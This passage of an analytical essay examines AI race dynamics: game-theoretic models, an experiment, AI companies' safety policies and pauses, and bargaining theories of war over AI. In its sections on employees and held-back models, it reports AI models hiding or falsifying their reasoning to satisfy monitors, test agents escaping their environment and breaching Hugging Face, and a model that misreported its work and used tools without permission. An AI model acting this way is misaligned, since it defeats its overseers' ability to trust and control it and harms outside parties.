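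The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing their results. American scientists grew secretive as the path to a bomb became clearer. They later went ahead with the first test even though some of them still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that decisive races are more dangerous, though the spread of the war would explain the secrecy and haste just as well.

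Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. When enmity is high, this makes both sides less careful, because each side's care now partly protects an outcome in which its rival wins. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own capability, each may take only half as much care as it would if the loser couldn't cause a disaster.

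Enmity also affects what a laggard does. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a wide gap between bitter rivals can make the race more dangerous.

### Longer and more crowded races

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race of many rounds, with a payoff in each round and a large prize at the end. Careless players move faster than careful ones but may have a setback that destroys everything they have earned. A third kind of player starts carefully and then copies its opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

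Suppose that careless players are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the race is short enough for the final prize to outweigh everything else. Two players of the same kind share the prize. If both are careless, they get it 1.5 times as quickly, but each may lose their share to a setback. If the probability of a setback is p, both do better by being careful when 1 is greater than 1.5(1 − p), which means p is above 33 per cent. But a careful player who meets a careless one loses the whole prize, so carefulness spreads by imitation only when p is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, players become careless over time although they would all be better off careful.

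Han and colleagues advise against restraining players when the risk is below 33 per cent, because carelessness then makes the players better off. But they measure welfare by the players' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone outside the race, so their result isn't enough to justify the same advice for AI.

Careful play spreads at much lower levels of risk when a race is so long that the gains from each round outweigh the final prize, because a careless player endangers those steady gains for a distant reward. In short races, adding players makes the problem worse, because one careless player is enough to win. If each player has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is 64 per cent with two players but only 33 per cent with five.

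Companies can join a crowded race even if they would rather nobody ran it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

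Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would be worth 15 to the firm that builds it and carries a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would cost every firm 100. A firm on its own would expect 12 (80 per cent of 15) minus 20 (20 per cent of 100), or −8, and would not build it. If nine others are already racing, the firm would expect −20 if it stayed out and −18.8 if it joined, because joining gives it a tenth of the expected 12. So it joins, unless doing so would add more than about one percentage point to the risk.

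By the same reasoning, an AI company that calls for regulation while racing may be sincere, because it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, whereas in the simple prisoner's dilemma one firm's restraint doesn't change its rivals' best choice.

### Testing the idea with real players

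The models show what would happen if developers weighed their payoffs in a certain way, but not whether people actually weigh them that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the long race, with money at stake. They recruited players online, paired them at random, and gave each the role of a company.

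In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small sum:

| Payoff to | against Safe | against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then have a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. Losers faced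 no such risk and kept their payments from each round.

If both players always choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets half the prize plus 9, or 59. A lone Unsafe player would have 121.6 before any setback and keeps it with a probability of 0.4 when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, so it expects 48.6. The full set of payoffs at that level of risk is:

| Payoff to | against always Safe | against always Unsafe |
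|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which Always Safe is the better choice for a player who is more than 68 per cent sure that the other will also choose it. The type of game depends on the maximum risk. At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does, earning 109.4 against Safe and 61.2 against Unsafe. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players get slightly more than two Safe ones. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and a stag hunt between 51 and 92 per cent. At 90 per cent, a player needs to be only 3 per cent sure that the other will play Safe to prefer Safe.

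On these figures, players should have been far more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that they would be more careful, and preregistered the prediction by recording it before they collected the data. But players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Their other preregistered prediction, that people's taste for risk would be related to how they played, also failed. The researchers measured taste for risk by offering players a choice of gambles.

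The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the others. These players chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, but they also differed in other ways. About 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, for example, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

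### What the players seemed to respond to

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. They analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round. The clearest pattern was that players responded to what their opponent had done. In one of their main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

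Since the pairing was random, players probably influenced each other. It is less clear whether they were reacting to the last move or to the whole course of the race. A preregistered type of analysis, which allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, found a weaker link between players' choices and their opponent's last move. For players who had just chosen Safe, the link was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

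The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Fear of falling behind may well have influenced some players, but we couldn't rely on the effect until someone had predicted it in advance and found it in new data.

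Allowing players to copy each other also changes the game. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, while the other opens with Unsafe and copies the first player from then on. The second player makes only one Unsafe move, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, its chance of a setback is under 7 per cent and its expected payoff is about 103, compared with 59 if it always chose Safe. So when copying is possible, both players always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt only if players stick to one action throughout.

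When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies the researchers considered is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's previous move. Two players who do this choose Safe in every round. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback. When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, both players choose Unsafe in every round in equilibrium.

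Fernández Domingos and Han put these strategies into an evolutionary model, in which simulated players imitate those who earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random. When earnings strongly affect imitation, the most common strategy is always playing Unsafe at 10 per cent, opening with Unsafe and then copying at 60 per cent, and opening with Safe and then copying at 90 per cent. Under the same condition, Unsafe play almost disappears at 90 per cent, whereas real players chose it more than half the time. The model came closest to the real data when earnings mattered so little that a simulated player would imitate someone earning 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time. With that much noise, the fit is weak evidence that the model explains why people chose as they did.

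The experiment also can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had a rival. The unsafe option also paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it even without a race. The players were online volunteers playing for a few pounds, not executives with a company and colleagues to answer to and a reputation to protect. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) have since given the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

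More basically, players in the experiment risked only their own earnings, whereas the disasters people fear from AI would hurt others too. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Suppose a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings. If two tied players could each cause a setback, the confidence needed to choose Safe at 60 per cent would fall from 68 to 46 per cent, because both choosing Unsafe would be so dangerous. If a tied race could produce only one setback, which hit both players, the confidence needed would rise to 71 per cent.

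The size of the harm matters too. The players could lose no more than they had earned, but in an AI race a disaster could be far worse than winning is good. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, uses a model in which the winner's AI either works or brings doom to both sides. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the probability of doom passes 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Again, this applies better to governments than to companies, which bear only part of the harm they cause.

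### If second place is worth having

In most of these models, coming second is much worse than coming first, but in many real contests it is not. A company that finishes its AI model three months after a rival can still sell it, and several AI companies now lead the field together. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on AI finance, argues that no fortune awaits the first company to reach AGI, and that overspending and inflated share prices make it look as if one does.

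A modest second prize can make Safe the better choice when the risk is high. Suppose the experiment had paid 75 units to the winner and 25 to the loser, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player would get 30.4 units by always choosing Safe and 27.2 by always choosing Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe would still get 59 each. Safe would be dominant, so players would not need to trust each other to choose it. But with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe would still be dominant.

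The models support much of this objection. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are careful when enmity is low, because losing is tolerable. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect little corner-cutting in developing a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because coming second leaves a state only slightly worse off. The case for expecting a dangerous race therefore depends on AI being different from most products. It might be, if the leader could use its AI to improve the next one so quickly that nobody caught up.

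Developers act on how large they believe the prize is, and they may race for a prize that doesn't exist. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told prospective investors that it could address a market of $28.5 trillion. About 80 per cent of this was in business applications, although the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on information technology and software. A company that believes such figures has a reason to take risks even if the figures are wrong. Persuading it that second place would still be profitable could make it more careful without any change in the technology.

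## What competition has done to AI companies' safety decisions

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will take less care than it would alone. Since the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have produced a good deal of evidence on this, in the form of published safety rules, cancelled launches and public statements by their staff. The evidence shows what reasons people gave and in what order things happened, but not what either company would have done without competitors. It is also uneven, because a company has more reason to publicize holding a model back than cutting a month of testing.

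### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to take certain precautions once their models reach set levels of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

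Under the framework, OpenAI also "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause despite these conditions.

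The last condition does set a limit. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but no lower. If the rival had the same rule, it couldn't lower its safeguards in response, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. So two companies with this clause can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. But the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower theirs, and that company may have no rules.

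The condition about overall risk is weak because each company can meet it while their combined effect is significant. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and nine other companies each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add half a percentage point. Each could reasonably call its own addition insignificant, but together they would add 4.5 points. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason in the same way when they join a race they would prefer not to happen at all.

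Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy that had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

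The two lists can differ greatly. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing it. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

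Anthropic's decision to weaken a safety promise is the clearest evidence for the race models, because the company named competition as the reason. But rivals are also a convenient excuse for dropping a promise that has become hard to keep. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers pull ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected others to race, which is how players in a stag hunt can end up in the worse equilibrium.

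Anthropic has retained some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply only to very advanced models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives almost the same result. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

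Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying its own models if necessary. If all developers adopted this rule, they could all be careful, but they could also all hurry while each waited for proof about the others. One secretive developer would release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

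Whether Anthropic was right to change its policy depends on how rivals would have responded to a pause. Anthropic assumes they might well have carried on. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, however, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down makes its rivals slow down too. If real companies behave this way, Anthropic gave up a useful way to influence them. But a promise that a company can rewrite was probably never very convincing, and Anthropic's rewrite has made other companies' promises less convincing too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, reports that some close observers now consider all such commitments worthless.

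### Testing time and release dates

There is less evidence about whether competition has shortened testing. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI says it relies more on automated tests because new methods let it improve models more often, and its tests have to keep up. Even so, OpenAI may want to release each improvement so soon because of its rivals. A shorter review also isn't necessarily worse, since it may find the same faults.

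Anthropic also changed its schedule in October 2024, extending the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, unless a large increase in computing triggered one sooner. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. The policy alone does not show whether the change was a step towards more care or less.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Under its framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after its initial finding.

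OpenAI did a lot of safety work in those 27 days, and it may well have followed its rule. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard for Critical models and judged that Astra met it, and it had a commercial reason to finish quickly. The following Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

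### What employees say

Some people inside AI companies think competition is already making the companies reckless. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported him publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

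Those two opinions are compatible if the race models are right, because well-meaning developers take risks in those models too. But Hubinger's main complaint was that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. A developer with no rivals would face the same technical problem, so competition can explain only why companies keep developing AI before they have solved the problem.

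*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

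These sources know about tests that outsiders can't see, which makes their accounts valuable. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff. Some also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That is a prediction, and by November both companies had already passed up some profits for safety.

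### Decisions to hold back

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August.

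OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. It also reported that its caution had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", confirming the race models' assumption that care slows developers down. OpenAI held back anyway, at least for a while, but later said that the pauses had set it back competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

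In September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

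A company that cared only about speed would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by cancelling the model, because it already had new products on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, about two months after it dropped its promise to pause. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to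 a weaker model.

So the public waited about two months for a model of that class. This fits the race models fairly well, since a developer with a lead can give up part of it for safety. But being ahead of a trend doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead of every rival, and the company might have waited just as long without a lead.

Withholding a finished model also leaves much of the danger in place. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the danger depends on how carefully a team builds its AI, and a company that withholds a model has already built it. Its staff can keep using the model to write code and develop the next one, so the company loses sales but not necessarily its position in the race. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

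Delays to training are therefore better evidence against the race models than cancelled launches are. OpenAI's two-week pause was one such delay, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, to improve security for a recent model. Neither delay was long enough to show what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year and let its rivals overtake it.

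### Whether care can pay

Competition might also make companies more careful. According to the "race to the top" hypothesis, a safer company wins customers, avoids lawsuits and gains a good reputation, so its rivals have to catch up on safety as well as capability. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies described earlier, releasing early was worth one point more than testing, whatever the rival did. If an early release also lost a company more than one point through cancelled contracts, damages or bad publicity, testing would always be the better choice.

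That loss has to be likely as well as large. If customers or courts discover a fault only one time in five, the loss when they do has to exceed five points. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for faults that customers often run into themselves. It is much less plausible for faults that are rare, well hidden or mainly harmful to people other than the customer, which include most of the disasters that the race models are about.

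Customers would soon notice and complain about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, such as lying about having finished a job or using an outside service without asking. OpenAI may therefore have cancelled the model out of concern for the public or because it was a poor product. The Mythos decision is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because the most likely victims of hacking were people who weren't Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic may also have acted partly out of self-interest, since a wave of attacks using its model would have badly harmed the company.

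The hypothesis also predicts that companies will copy each other's safeguards, and to some extent they do. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced which dangers it tracks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But copying a rival's document is much easier than copying its conduct. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard that clearly reduces risk more than its own, provided it could do so at no greater cost than the rival, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. The race models are mainly about safeguards that cause delay, and there is little sign so far that companies copy those from each other.

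Governments may also account for some of the caution. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. TechSpot noted that a little over a week before OpenAI's August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate. His threat probably didn't cause the first pauses, which OpenAI says began immediately after the Hugging Face attack, some weeks before the announcement. But it may have affected how long the later ones lasted, or how openly the company described them.

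Unlike pressure from customers, a law can slow several competitors at once, so a company that obeys it does not have to fall behind the others. But an American law would not slow companies in China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as his reason for rejecting a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

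## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a settlement

Bessent's objection assumes that Washington and Beijing cannot make a deal that both would keep, even if both would be better off with one. War presents the same puzzle. Because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement follows it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most explanations of war overlook this. To explain why two states fought, one has to show what kept them from making a deal, not only that they wanted the same land or that nobody could stop them from attacking.

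### The deal that beats fighting

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from a war, and B can expect 40 minus 10, or 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the sum of the two sides' costs, regardless of who is stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. Unequal power by itself should therefore lead to unequal deals rather than war. A weak state can offer part of its territory in exchange for its survival, an option that a lone chimpanzee doesn't have when it meets a raiding party.

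Fearon's result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival and that each state acts as one person. He sets aside leaders who start wars because they won't be the ones who die, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice.

### Secrets and prizes that seem impossible to share

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7. A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 60, which together is more than there is to share. With these costs, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

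Rivals could share what they know about their own strength, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to misrepresent private information, such as the quality of its troops, because a state that looks stronger gets a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not change their minds just by saying its army was strong, because they had no reason to believe it, and proving it would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win.

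However, Fearon doubts that secrets about military strength are often the main problem. If they were, leaders who met unexpectedly stubborn opponents should sometimes have concluded that those opponents were stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Leaders much more often conclude that an opponent is more willing to fight than they had thought.

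Rivals may also fight because the prize looks indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold at a time. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions elsewhere. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Superintelligence may look indivisible too, since only one country can build it first. That country could share the income or the technology with others, but it would be hard to convince them that it would do so.

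### When one side is about to grow stronger

This is a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot believably promise not to exploit a later advantage. Suppose A is building something that will soon raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. After that, A can expect 80 from a war, so B can expect at most 20 from a settlement, compared with 30 from fighting now. So B attacks, although both sides agree about the odds and both would be better off if A took 60 and never asked for more. A might promise that, but B knows A would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

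A war like this is called preventive. B can have reason to start one if it expects to have to accept a much worse peace later, even if it doesn't fear that A will invade. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

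The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the territory yields an income of 10 a year for ten years. If A needs only one year to grow stronger, it can give B that year's income, and B can then hope for at most 19 of the remaining 90. B's total of 29 is slightly less than it could expect from fighting. If A needs four years, it can give B 40 in advance, which is more than B could expect from a war even if A then kept everything else. A state that grows slowly can therefore give its rival enough in advance that the rival doesn't have to trust it to share later.

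A could also limit its own growth. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.8, B could again hope for as much as 30 from a later settlement. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength.

### Defences that look like threats

States that want only to be safe can frighten each other when the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress threatens its neighbours much less than a missile does. A data centre is harder to judge, since the same chips can be used to run a customer-service program or to plan a cyberattack.

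Fearon accepts that a security dilemma can cause an arms race but denies that it explains war on its own, because two frightened states could still make a deal. A large enough advantage from striking first may prevent one. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A's probability of winning is 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, A can expect 65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 45, so no split of 100 will satisfy both. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55, some deals are still possible, but the bargaining range is 10, down from 20 with no first-strike advantage.

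Fearon thinks the smaller advantage is more realistic. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He also points out that some technologies that favour attack could make war less likely. If they make total victory and defeat more common and stalemates rarer, a cautious government may decide that war is too dangerous.

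States always have secrets and can never fully guarantee that they will keep their promises, yet most of them are at peace most of the time. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, concluded that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. We can therefore use the theory to identify what would make a war over AI more likely, but not to forecast whether one will happen.

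### Whether AI would change who wins

AI could cause a preventive war only if at least one government believed that AI was about to change the balance of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could change that balance. If AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic strength may depend on how many advanced chips it has. AI might also produce a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure. More seriously, it might find a rival's hidden nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work, so that the rival could no longer retaliate.

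They also expect the shift to be fast if AI takes over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

*China, the United States, and the AI Race*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, is more sceptical. It questions whether anything could happen in as little as six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. A lot depends on how quickly a state can turn better AI into military power. A superintelligent system might design a missile shield in a week, but people or machines would still have to build, test and install it, and rivals might notice. Cyberweapons are more worrying because a state could use them almost as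 soon as it had written them.

A government might act on the fear of such a shift even if the shift never came. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems. The historical evidence is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States let China build the bomb after seriously considering crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

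### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could prevent such a shift without a war. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tries to monopolize superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would have reason to act because the state might dominate them if it kept control of its AI and endanger them if it lost control.

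In the earlier example, suppose B can sabotage A's project and lose only 2, instead of the 10 it would lose in a war. A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.6, so a settlement gives B between 30 and 50. Subtracting the 2 leaves B with between 28 and 48, compared with at most 20 if it lets A finish. If A foresees this, it has much less reason to start the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate its actions against a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then quietly damage its training runs, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. The researchers argue that a state could not reliably protect a project from all this. A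 buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still get in.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that the leading AI powers already face a threat of mutual sabotage, but that states need to maintain this deterrent. It recommends that they tell one another which projects they would attack and how, build large data centres far from cities, and keep chips away from reckless governments. It also recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

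The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests, because a nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, while a saboteur has to act before the rival project succeeds. The saboteur therefore has to judge from outside how close the project is, and might attack an ordinary business or act too late to stop the project. The policy is in effect a threat of preventive attack, with the same problem of private information that makes such attacks dangerous.

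Secrecy makes this harder. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. A state that hides its attacks will find it hard to build a reputation for making them, and a state whose training run fails because of a bug may blame its rival. Preparing for sabotage could also create its own security dilemma, since a hacker who can corrupt a model may be able to steal it.

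Inspections would help, but they complicate the case against a moratorium on dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because states could not verify that others were obeying it. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to let inspectors in, which may be right. But if inspectors could reliably tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, a moratorium would be much more practical too. Without such inspections, states may well sabotage one another's projects, but we should not count on this to keep the peace.

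### Is it an arms race?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, contrary to the usual picture of a race between the United States and China. An article in The Wire China likewise argues that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, although many people in Washington worry about losing such a race.

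Spending gives this view some support. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese companies have focused more on making models efficient and putting them to use. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also talk about AGI, and a country may spend less because it cannot buy enough chips rather than because it has a different goal.

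*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that talk of a race helps to create one. Governments use it to justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as evidence that a race is under way. Because of American export controls, for instance, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, for sale in China. DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, a model that competed with American ones in early 2025. American officials saw this as a sign that the controls had gaps and that more were needed. Chinese state media took it to mean that the controls had failed and that China should rely on its own technology.

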